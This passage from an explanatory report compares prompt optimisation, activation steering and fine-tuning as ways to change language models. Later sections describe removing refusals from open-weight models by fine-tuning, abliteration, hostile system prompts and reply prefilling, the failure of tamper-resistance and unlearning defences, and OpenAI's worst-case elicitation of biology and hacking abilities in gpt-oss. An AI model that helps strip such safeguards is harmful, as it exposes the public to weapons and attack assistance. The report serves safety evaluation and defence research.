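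The comparison shows which method does more with few trial runs, and GEPA has the advantage because it uses written feedback as well as scores. It doesn't show how much training could achieve with more runs. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects with GRPO use up to hundreds of thousands of trial runs, many times more than they allowed. A version of GEPA that sometimes merges two prompts did slightly better on HotpotQA, but its IFBench score fell to 28.2, well below the untouched model's.

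GEPA also works on closed models. It raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini on the same six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2, although the paper doesn't compare it with fine-tuning on that model. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score to 62.0, about three quarters of the same gain. A business could therefore develop a prompt cheaply on a small open-weight model and then use it on a closed one.

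A prompt can also supply facts that a model lacks. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o, another closed OpenAI model, write code for a new type of AMD chip. Before GEPA's search, its programs used about 4% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average, even with up to ten rounds of corrections. During the search, failed programs triggered look-ups in the technical manuals, and GEPA added the lessons to the prompt. With one finished prompt, the average rose to 27%. Petrov and colleagues found that a prefix couldn't teach a tiny model to count digits, but GPT-4o could already program, and information about the chip was enough to make it much better at this task.

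Prompts can lower a score by even more. The same researchers also searched for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME 2025. The prompt they found kept the original instructions but scattered trivia among them, such as the facts that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Most of the model's replies ended with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer, so it probably hadn't become worse at mathematics. A prompt can therefore change the score on this test by at least 66 percentage points, but much of that change comes from how the model presents its answer.

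### When a search finds a better prompt

Optimizing a prompt with GEPA does not always improve a model's score. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. The score on IFBench rose from 35.0 to 39.1, but the score on AIME 2025 barely changed, going from 47.0 to 46.9.

Their explanation is statistical. A search has to tell better prompts from worse ones, and a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so every measured score includes some luck. Suppose researchers test N system prompts on one question, with M answers for each prompt, and let pₙ be the true success rate with prompt n. The expected variance of the measured scores is

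(N − 1)/N² × Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) × Σₙ (pₙ − p̄)²

where p̄ is the average of the true success rates. The part before the plus sign is luck, and it shrinks as M grows. The part after it is the real difference between the prompts, which is all that a search can learn from.

Luck can easily hide real differences between prompts. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 30 questions correctly and answers each one once, its score has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A search that compares prompts whose true success rates differ by 2 points will therefore often choose the wrong one. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 point would take about 2,500 answers per prompt.

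Gao and colleagues found that the real differences between prompts were larger than the random variation in scores on IFBench, but smaller on AIME. Testing on more AIME questions didn't solve this, because a prompt that helped on one question could hurt on another, which brought the prompts' average scores closer together.

They therefore searched for prompts using only the few questions on which the prompts' success rates differed most. With two questions from AIME 2024, they found a prompt that raised the score on AIME 2025 from 47.0 to 54.0 and on AIME 2026 from 54.4 to 62.2. The prompt was an instruction to write out the model's unedited train of thought, including doubts and dead ends. It also helped a larger Qwen model with 30 billion weights.

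This method isn't reliable either. A different pair of questions led to a prompt that scored 50.1 on AIME 2025, and one search on a single question led to one that scored 45.0, below the starting point. With a smaller Qwen model, the best gain on that test was 1.4 points. Still, a prompt that added 7 points on AIME existed, so GEPA's failure there didn't show that prompts couldn't help.

*What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compared nine strategies for choosing which examples the rewriting model receives during the search, including only failures, a mixture of failures and successes, and no examples. No strategy performed best on all five sets of problems tested with Qwen3.5-9B.

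Showing only failures produced the highest average gain, at 8.0 points. Nearly all of this came from LiveBench-Math, where the score rose from 34.0 to 67.7. The average gain on the other four sets was about 1.5 points. Some of the LiveBench-Math gain may reflect shorter answers rather than better mathematics, because answers that ran past a length limit counted as failures.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, showing only failures lowered the score by 3.1 points. In one direct comparison, the new prompt corrected 26% of the model's wrong answers but made 20% of its right answers wrong. Because the model had started with nearly twice as many right answers as wrong ones, the total number of right answers fell.

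The search strategy can also determine whether the prompt improves at all. On HotpotQA, six of the nine strategies ended with the prompt they started from, which scored about 37%. A strategy that alternated between showing examples and showing none found a prompt that scored 45%. So a business that tries one prompt optimiser without success has learned little about how well its model could do with a better prompt.

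### Searching for prompts while training the weights

Someone with open weights can combine prompts with training. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) did this in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*. They used DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, both much larger than the models in the studies above.

In each round, the model attempts the same problems under several system prompts. Reinforcement learning uses the scores from these attempts to adjust the model's weights. The program also ranks the prompts against each other and updates a skill rating for each one. A fixed copy of the original model then reviews the attempts made under the winning prompt and edits that prompt to create a new one. Prompts with high or uncertain ratings are more likely to appear in later rounds.

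Combining prompt search with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone on all four tests. The score rose from 56.3% to 60.6% on AIME 2025 and from 50.0% to 52.7% on HMMT 2025, both mathematics competitions, and from 38.8% to 45.1% on BeyondAIME, a harder set of problems. On questions that require web-style searches, it rose from 44.2% to 48.6%. Prompt search alone also scored lower than the combination on every test, improving quickly at first and then levelling off.

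Neither prompt search nor reinforcement learning alone was consistently better. They scored about the same on mathematics. On the search questions, reinforcement learning reached 44.2% and prompt search 34.0%, but the test had only 64 questions, so this is a difference of six or seven questions.

Agrawal and colleagues found the reverse on HotpotQA, where prompts beat reinforcement learning by 19 points. Zhang and colleagues took some of their questions from the same source, but the two experiments differed in the model, the search software and the version of prompt search. The software in Agrawal's experiment followed a fixed sequence of steps, each with its own prompt, while the model in Zhang's experiment decided when to search. Good instructions may be easier to write for a fixed step than for an open-ended search. The ranking of prompts and training depends on the set-up, and neither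 study shows that one is stronger in general.

Prompts have one practical advantage over trained weights, which is that people can proofread them. Nobody can do that with 671 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues read the mathematical rules that their program had added to its prompts, and they found and corrected mistakes in two of them.

### Prompting a model into a new habit

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defined 23 habits in how AI assistants approach tasks, such as asking questions before starting or guessing without saying so, and measured them in 18 models on 86 everyday tasks. Each model could search the web, run code and ask a simulated user questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol answered. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, labelled the transcripts. It agreed with the majority of human annotators in 84% of the cases used to check it.

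For each habit, the researchers found the form a model showed least often and added an instruction to the system prompt asking for it. For example, they told the model to use emoji or ornamental symbols in all its headings. They did this with Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model with 31 billion weights, and the 12-billion-weight model from the same family.

In the larger model, the average frequency of the requested behaviour rose from 3.6% to 23.0%. Since a behaviour that already appears 3.6% of the time can rise by at most 96.4 points, the share of the possible change is

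(after − before) / (100% − before)

which comes to about 20%. The table applies the same formula to some of the individual habits.

| Requested behaviour, Gemma 4 31B | Before | After | Share of possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss something other than what the user asked for | 1.9% | 100.0% | 100% |
| Use decorative symbols throughout | 16.5% | 98.4% | 98% |
| Ask the user questions both before and after the first answer | 6.3% | 52.7% | 50% |
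| End with only a general offer of more help | 0.3% | 45.0% | 45% |
| Search the web only after the first answer | 4.3% | 37.2% | 34% |
| Give no reasons for recommendations | 0.8% | 16.7% | 16% |
| Leave out whatever depends on missing information | 1.6% | 11.6% | 10% |
| Give a source for each important claim | 4.1% | 6.6% | 3% |
| Explain each step of the work in detail | 0.6% | 2.7% | 2% |

The average gain was 19.5 points, but half of the 23 habits gained 5.8 points or less. Without the off-topic answers and the decorative symbols, the average drops to about 13 points.

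The model was no less likely to follow harmful instructions than helpful ones. In every run, it followed the instruction to ignore the user's request, which made it useless, but it mostly failed to follow an instruction to cite sources. This may be because a model can add symbols or change the subject in any sentence, while citing sources throughout an answer requires it to search for them first and keep track of which claim came from which source.

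Some of the figures are also low because the model had few chances to show the behaviour. A model can't search "only after the first answer" if the user accepts that answer and leaves. The instruction to explain each step applied to work with tools, and Gemma models often finish a task without running any code. For these habits, the table understates the true share of the possible change, because the formula counts every conversation as one that could have shown the behaviour. The figures at the bottom of the table are also too small to mean much. The 2.7% for detailed explanations is seven labels out of 258, and the labelling model makes mistakes.

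The smaller Gemma model had nearly the same average, rising from 3.3% to 21.5%. Song and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the changes in the two models, which suggests that results from one model predict those from another in the same family. But that figure depends heavily on a few very large changes. When the habits are only ranked by size of change, the correlation is 0.69, and some habits changed by quite different amounts in the two models. An instruction to plan the work systematically, for example, raised that behaviour to 31% in the small model and only 8% in the large one.

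Each instruction also changed habits it didn't mention, though usually by less. The researchers measured these changes with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of percentages. If a model goes from asking questions in 10% of tasks to asking them in 40%, the distance is 0.3. In the larger model, the average distance was 0.29 for the habit that the instruction targeted and 0.10 for the others. Two different models in the study were about 0.20 apart on the average habit, so a single instruction can change its target more than a typical switch to another model would.

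These figures could all be higher in other conditions. Song and colleagues tried only one instruction per habit, whereas GEPA and similar programs try many and keep the best. The team also chose the rarest form of each behaviour, which is a severe test; a pharmacy that wants its assistant to ask about allergies slightly more often needs a much smaller change. Both models are also small compared with Kimi K3.1 Pro or the leading closed models, which may follow instructions more reliably.

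Reading transcripts is a better way to check whether such an instruction has worked than asking the model. When Song and colleagues asked 14 models about their own habits, the answers matched what the models most often did for only 51% of the habits, compared with 33% for random answers.

### Training one model on another's transcripts

In the same study, the researchers tried to change all 23 habits at once by training Gemma 4 12B on transcripts from Claude Opus 5, a closed Anthropic model whose habits differed most from Gemma's. They used supervised fine-tuning, which taught Gemma to reproduce what Opus had written, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trained Gemma to favour Opus's transcript over its own for the same task.

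Neither supervised fine-tuning nor DPO brought Gemma's habits noticeably closer to Opus's. On a scale where 1 means identical habits, Gemma's similarity to Opus was 0.604 before training, 0.601 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.607 after DPO. Neither change was statistically significant, and the DPO gain closed less than 1% of the gap. After training with either method, Gemma was more like Opus in how it rechecked its work after criticism and less like it in how it handled missing information, but these changes could also have been due to chance.

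The experiment used too little training to show that habits are immune to it. Supervised fine-tuning used 258 transcripts and updated the model 27 times, and DPO updated it 75 times. Both took small steps and used LoRA, which saves computing power by training only a small set of extra weights. The researchers tried one setup for each method and tested the results on only 17 tasks. They chose Gemma 4 12B because it was the only model in their study they had the computing power to train.

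The study also does not show that prompts change habits more than training does. Each prompt targeted a single habit, while the training targeted the whole pattern and used transcripts that mixed Opus's habits with everything else it did. A fair test would train Gemma on examples of one habit, such as citing sources, and compare the result with the best prompt for that habit.

### How a steering vector works

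The simplest form of activation steering starts with pairs of answers that differ in one trait. To make a model more enthusiastic, for example, a researcher collects enthusiastic and neutral answers to the same questions, runs them all through the model and records the signals at one layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = (average signal for enthusiastic answers) − (average signal for neutral answers)

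When the model later answers a new question, the software adds this vector to its signals at the same layer. If h is the original signal, the new one is

h′ = h + cv

where c sets the strength. Real signals are lists of thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the enthusiastic answers average (3, 1) and the neutral ones (1, 2), the vector is (2, −1). With a strength of 0.5, a signal of (2, 2) becomes (3, 1.5).

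Researchers call this method DiffMean, short for difference in means. Another method, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction in which the recorded signals vary most. A third, RePS, trains the vector on pairs of preferred and rejected answers but leaves the model's weights unchanged.

A prompt also changes these signals, but only by adding vectors that ordinary words produce. Steering can add any vector at any strength. This gives it more freedom in principle, but it is difficult to find a vector that produces the right behaviour on every question.

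### Steering compared with prompting

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, compared the methods on three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They tested 72 traits of personality, sentiment and language, each at one of three levels of detail. For example, the model has to sound enthusiastic at the broadest level, express its enthusiasm in a particular way, such as celebratory emphasis, at the middle level, and use a particular word, such as "hooray", at the finest level.

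Another model scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how well it showed the trait, how well it followed the user's instructions and how fluent it was. The researchers then took the harmonic mean of the three scores, which a single low score reduces more than it would an ordinary average. For example, scores of 4, 4 and 1 have an ordinary average of 3 but a harmonic mean of 2. The measure therefore reflects both the size of a change and any harm to the model's other abilities. The table averages their published results over the three models and three types of trait.

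| Method | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Prompt | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Steering, PCA | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Steering, DiffMean | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Steering, RePS | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The best steering method matched a plain prompt on broad traits. When the task required exact wording, prompts worked as well as they had on broad traits, but DiffMean and PCA did no better than no steering. A plausible explanation is that the usual method adds the same vector at every step, which pushes the whole text in one direction, whereas "hooray" has to appear at one suitable point. The type of trait mattered much less than the level of detail. Averaged over all three levels, RePS scored between about 2.3 and 2.4 for each type.

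Steering looks better than prompting if answers are scored only on how well they show the trait. For broad traits, RePS averaged 2.97 on this measure, compared with 2.57 for a plain prompt and 2.82 for a prompt with examples. It lost this advantage in the overall score because its answers were less fluent or followed the user's instructions less well. Xu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied the steering strength. Stronger steering tended to make the trait more obvious, but beyond a certain point the answers got worse, so the best overall scores came at moderate strengths.

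These results don't establish how strong steering can be. The researchers chose the steering strength for each trait using only a few test questions and don't claim to have found the best settings. They tested single questions, one trait at a time, and never combined steering with a prompt, although anyone who has the weights can do both. Neither they nor Song and colleagues tested political opinions or moral values, which may be easier or harder to change than enthusiasm or the use of symbols.

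For traits like these, a customer of a closed model probably loses little by not being able to steer it, because a prompt with a few examples works at least as well. This depends on the model following the prompt. Developers train models to refuse some requests however the user phrases them, and access to the weights matters much more for those requests.

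## Experiments in altering open-weight models

Anyone with a model's weights can make it stop refusing requests, and for a small model this can take minutes. Giving a model an ability it lacks takes far more data, money and expertise, and published attempts have had mixed results.

A model that refuses to explain how to pick a lock has usually learned how locks work, but its developer has trained it to refuse. A model whose training data never covered locks lacks the ability to explain them. Both models score zero on a test, so refusal and inability are easy to confuse. Retraining helps to distinguish them, because a model that gives good answers on a whole subject after only a few dozen examples must have learned most of that subject already.

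### Full and low-rank fine-tuning

Fine-tuning repeats one step many times. The software gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have brought the output closer. It then adjusts the weights slightly in those directions. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model.

Most of a model's weights are in large grids called matrices. A matrix W with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns contains 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 weights. Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues presented in 2022, leaves W alone and trains a correction made from two much thinner matrices:

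W′ = W + BA

If B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, together they contain 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% of 67 million. The number 16 is the rank, and whoever does the training chooses it.

A low rank restricts what the correction can do. Matrix A reduces a signal of 8,192 numbers to 16, and matrix B uses those 16 to build the change in the output. The change is therefore always a mixture of the same 16 vectors, and the signal determines only the amount of each. LoRA can still change the ratios of attention within a layer, which a prefix can't.

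### What retraining costs

LoRA mainly saves memory. In a typical setup, each trained weight takes about 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for the calculated adjustment, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. A fixed weight takes only two. Full fine-tuning of the 8,192 by 8,192 matrix therefore takes about 1.07 gigabytes, while LoRA at rank 16 takes about 0.14.

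Training small added matrices instead of all the weights reduces the memory needed to fine-tune a model with 8 billion weights from about 128 gigabytes to 17, which fits on one high-end consumer graphics card if the training examples are short. The altered model is also easy to share, because people who already have the original need only the added matrices.

The saving in computation is smaller. Each example still has to pass through all the fixed weights, and the error still has to pass back through them. LoRA skips only calculating an adjustment for each fixed weight, which is about a third of the total computation.

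The largest models therefore remain expensive to retrain. By the same arithmetic, full fine-tuning of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion weights, would take about 45 terabytes of memory, or roughly 320 of Nvidia's H200 data-centre processors. LoRA would still need about 40 of them, because the fixed weights alone fill 5.6 terabytes. Compressing those weights to four bits each would reduce this to about a dozen processors. These figures exclude the memory needed for the training examples. Reinforcement learning is more expensive still, because the model has to generate many attempts at each problem before the software can adjust any weights.

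### Removing refusals by training

News reports in late August 2026 said that researchers could alter every open-weight model they tested without loss of ability. The reports were based on *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine ways of altering models, most of them forms of fine-tuning, on 21 models with up to 8 billion weights. The researchers tried 40 settings for each combination of model and method, for a total of about 7,500 runs.

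An automatic grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For each model, the researchers then took the highest-scoring version that had lost no more than a tenth of the model's original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. All 21 models scored at least 0.74, and the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

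The phrase "without loss of ability" in the news reports is therefore slightly too strong, since a model that began with 50% on MMLU-Pro could fall to 45% and stay within the limit. The limit matters because a model can lose its knowledge along with its refusals. When the researchers dropped the limit and looked only for the most harmful answers, one Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. The grader also rewards answers that sound convincing, which can still be wrong.

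LoRA was nearly as effective as full fine-tuning, with an average score of 0.81 compared with 0.82. The best method, which combined fine-tuning with a jailbreak, averaged 0.84. Even harmless training data weakened refusals somewhat. The limited change LoRA makes to a model may be enough because, as Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024, a single direction in the model's internal signals largely controls refusal.

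The few larger models that Hossain and colleagues tried were no more resistant than the smaller ones. After LoRA training on 64 examples, Llama 3 with 70 billion weights scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion. Qwen3 with 32 billion weights scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its 8-billion version. The larger models may have scored higher because a more capable model gives better answers once it stops refusing. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 40 times the size of the largest model in this experiment, so the main obstacle to altering it is probably the cost of the hardware.

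### Removing refusals without training

Abliteration, the direct edit of the weights described earlier, needs no training and costs almost nothing on a small model. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, gave models hundreds of requests that a person planning an attack might make. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights scored 97 out of 100 for safety before abliteration and about 3 afterwards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. All 13 abliterated models in the test failed, The National reported in *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026).

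In the same test, unaltered open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones, so the difference between the two kinds came from what people can do to the models after release. The test measured whether a model provided what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on the answer.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examined three models with 1 to 9 billion weights, two of which had special protection. The developers of SafeLM had built safety into its original training, and a version of Llama 3.2 carried a safeguard meant to ruin the model's usefulness if someone retrained it for harm. The researchers tested two methods that involved no retraining. One combined a hostile system prompt with control over how the reply began, and the other suppressed refusal in the model's internal signals. Both led to substantially more harmful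 answers.

Safeguards against retraining can therefore fail against attacks that don't involve retraining. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found the same weakness in other safeguards and attributed it to harmful knowledge that remains in the model from its original training. It proposed including abliteration in safety training so that the model learns to keep refusing despite it. In the researchers' own tests, this made both abliteration and harmful fine-tuning less successful.

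Training-free methods aren't always stronger than methods that train the model further. In TamperBench, a method that changed only the internal signals had comparatively mild effects on the models with 7 or 8 billion weights. A developer who wants to know how easily a model's refusals can be removed has to try both kinds of method.

Removing an open-weight model's refusals may also affect closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, where the developer's monitoring makes them harder to find directly.

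### Training models to resist tampering

Developers have tried to make refusals last by simulating attacks during safety training. One form of this tamper-resistant training, called TAR, repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, then adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective. Developers hope that harmful fine-tuning will then make little progress.

In TamperBench, the TAR-protected version of Llama 3 that the method's inventors published had a worst-case harm score 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's. But even before any attack, it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 8 percentage points of this drop, and wrong answers accounted for the rest.

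Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences, including TAR, and applied each to three models with 8 billion weights. Two of the defences lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to between 7% and 9%, about the same as random guessing, but attackers could still bring the average harm score to 0.70 or more. Four others made almost no difference on the two chat models. TAR lowered the average harm score on one model from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two.

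Some defences worked against a much weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and data with only 2% harmful examples. With carefully chosen settings, the defence Booster lowered one Qwen model's harm score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The two defences tested this way were Booster and a version of TAR, and with either one, every model still reached a harm score of at least 0.82 after an unrestricted LoRA attack. The unrestricted result is the relevant one for open weights because someone with a downloaded copy can choose both the data and the number of steps.

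Inventors often report that these defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but according to Hossain and colleagues, outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred. An inventor who tries one attack with one group of settings may miss the settings that defeat the defence, so TamperBench searches through 40 groups.

Attempts to remove knowledge after training have the same weakness. These "unlearning" methods train a finished model to behave as if it had never learned a subject. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who reversed them by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. That is too few to teach a model a field of science, so the methods had evidently hidden the knowledge, much as refusal training does, rather than removed it.

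Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. If they are right, tamper-resistant training can only make safeguards harder to remove, and so far it hasn't made them much harder to remove.

### OpenAI's attempt to add dangerous abilities

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its open-weight model with about 120 billion weights. Before the release, the company's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed the attacker would be a skilled group with good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

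The researchers first used a short stage of reinforcement learning to bring the model's refusal rate for unsafe requests close to 0%. The model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. They then used reinforcement learning to make it better at biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to search the web while it worked on expert questions and looked for mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.

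The researchers mainly compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model, using a version of o3 without refusals for the biology tests. For biology, they also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows the retrained model's results.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how in biology that is rarely written down | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
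| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Lower | Not compared |
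| Simulated networks to break into | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

On average, the retrained model scored below o3 on OpenAI's own tests and matched it on SecureBio's. OpenAI had judged that o3 was below its "High" risk level, which for biology means that a model could give a novice meaningful help creating a known biological threat.

Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search. On the long written answers, the released model scored about 0% because it always refused, while the retrained model beat the human experts' score of 20%. Nearly all the knowledge this required must already have been in the model. The researchers built training data specifically for finding errors in protocols, but the retrained model still scored below the experts' 54% on that task.

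The researchers had fewer ways to improve gpt-oss at cybersecurity. The original model never refused any of the test problems, so they had no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to search the web in 74% of cases, and what it found helped only 4% of the time. Its score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as losing track of time or giving up on a promising approach, and gpt-oss had already had extensive training on those.

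Copying a stronger model's successful attempts, or picking the best of several next steps, added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching for flaws in a downloaded program, but probably not when trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

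These results are a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve, because the training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and the researchers didn't try further training on large amounts of biology text. They also didn't retrain the other open-weight models, so the comparison understates what those models could do in the worst case and overstates gpt-oss's lead over them.

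The choice of o3 as a yardstick is also open to question, because by the time OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. A developer that asks only whether its model is more dangerous than what people can already download will approve each small increase in risk, even if the increases add up to a large one. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

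The finding that gpt-oss remained less capable than o3 doesn't apply to later models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far more capable than gpt-oss was, so an attacker who starts with it may not need to add any capability.

It is unclear whether another developer of open-weight models has since published a similar test. Tse and colleagues consider such tests necessary before an open-weight release, because ordinary testing gives only a lower bound on what an altered version could do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls them crucial for the same reason.

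### Filtering the training data

A developer can also limit what outsiders add by controlling what the model learns in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with models that had never read much about the biology of dangerous pathogens. The team came from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on the same amount of text but with different filters:

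1. A language model read 24,453 scientific documents on biology that could help with weapons as well as medicine, and drew up a list of telling terms.
2. A simple word search checked every training document against the list. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in.
3. The strict filter removed all the others. A milder version, for the last phase of training, passed them to a small classifier that kept the harmless ones.

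The strict filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the last phase. The milder filter removed 5.0% in the last phase. Most of the discarded text was probably harmless, since the team preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

The researchers measured the result with a public multiple-choice test on facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that never shows the model the options side by side, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

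The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over about 10,000 steps, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The models remained substantially resistant to learning it. By their comparison, this was more than ten times as much retraining as the best defences added after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid one of those other defences but had no effect on the filtered models' ignorance.

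The attack used little computing power and data in absolute terms. A run took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which would cost around $100 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour each. The 305 million tokens were about 0.06% of the 550 billion each model was originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can easily run a few thousand more.

The inventors expect the text to be the main expense of such an attack. The documents and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to create, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how good the text must be for the attack to work. The resistance figure also comes from the inventors' own attacks, and the history of tamper-resistant training gives reason to be cautious about such figures.

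### What filtering missed

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary first. A user with a search tool could therefore make up for much of what the filter had removed, although that user could also read the search results without the model's help.

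Another defence, circuit-breaking, disrupts a model's internal signals when the model processes text on a forbidden subject. It prevented the filtered models from using the summaries, but every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the summaries.

To strengthen the filter, the team had a language model write false versions of the 24,453 documents behind the word list and added them to the training data, so that the filtered models would learn wrong answers. This often raised the models' test scores instead. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

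Filtering also seems to work poorly on dispositions. Other teams had removed rude and otherwise harmful text from training data, and their models were sometimes easier to push into harmful behavior than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to agree to a harmful request. A model can develop a willingness to help with anything from almost any text, but a fact about a virus may appear in only a small share of the training documents, and a model trained on none of them can't work it out.

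The experiment covers a narrow case. The models were small and much weaker than other open-weight models of the same size, and the researchers hadn't trained them to hold a conversation. Multiple-choice questions also measure factual knowledge, and a person who wanted to cause harm would need much more than that. Still, the result is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive a serious attempt at retraining, and the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, ranks data filtering among the two most important measures for open-weight models. (The other is testing with full access to the weights.)

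### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

For OpenAI's gpt-oss, however, filtering the training data seems to have made little difference to the model's ability in biology. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from the data and cut several sets of biology text by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology text had not been reduced in this way. They removed both models' refusals and expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but the two did about equally well.

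This comparison mainly shows that halving the relevant training data does little, not what thorough filtering would do for a model of that size, although people sometimes cite it as evidence against filtering. If a fact appears in 100 training documents and the developer deletes 50, the model can still learn it from the others. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed every document with two or more suspicious terms, after which a fact might survive in one or two documents, or in none. The two OpenAI models, one closed and one open, may also have differed in other ways that affect biology scores, since the researchers matched them only on general tests.

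The more serious doubt is whether filtering would work as well on larger models. Casper and colleagues note that larger models may learn more from each document, so a filter thorough enough for a model with 6.9 billion weights might leave too much behind for one with a trillion. They also point out that most developers who filter don't publish how much text they removed, which makes filters hard to compare.

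The evidence is less encouraging for Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. Its developers left out sequences that could be misused, but *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that attackers may be able to restore the missing abilities by fine-tuning. It also reports that, without any fine-tuning, Evo 2's internal signals could be used to predict how harmful a virus was, about as accurately as with a model trained on unfiltered data. Sequences from permitted organisms may contain enough general biology to make up for the missing data.

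Filtering training data probably works best when the unwanted knowledge forms a separate field with its own vocabulary and few uses elsewhere. Casper and colleagues doubt that hacking is such a field, because people who defend computer systems need to know much of what attackers know. Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it trained without some cybersecurity data, don't measure how much retraining would restore the lost skill.

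## Training a closed model through its developer

A business can't download GPT-4.1 and retrain it, but it has been able to pay OpenAI to do the training, a service called hosted fine-tuning. In experiments, hosted fine-tuning has changed closed models about as much as open-weight ones. But the service is becoming rare. By late 2026, OpenAI had closed its version to new customers, and neither Google nor Anthropic documented one for its strongest models.

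### From upload to finished model

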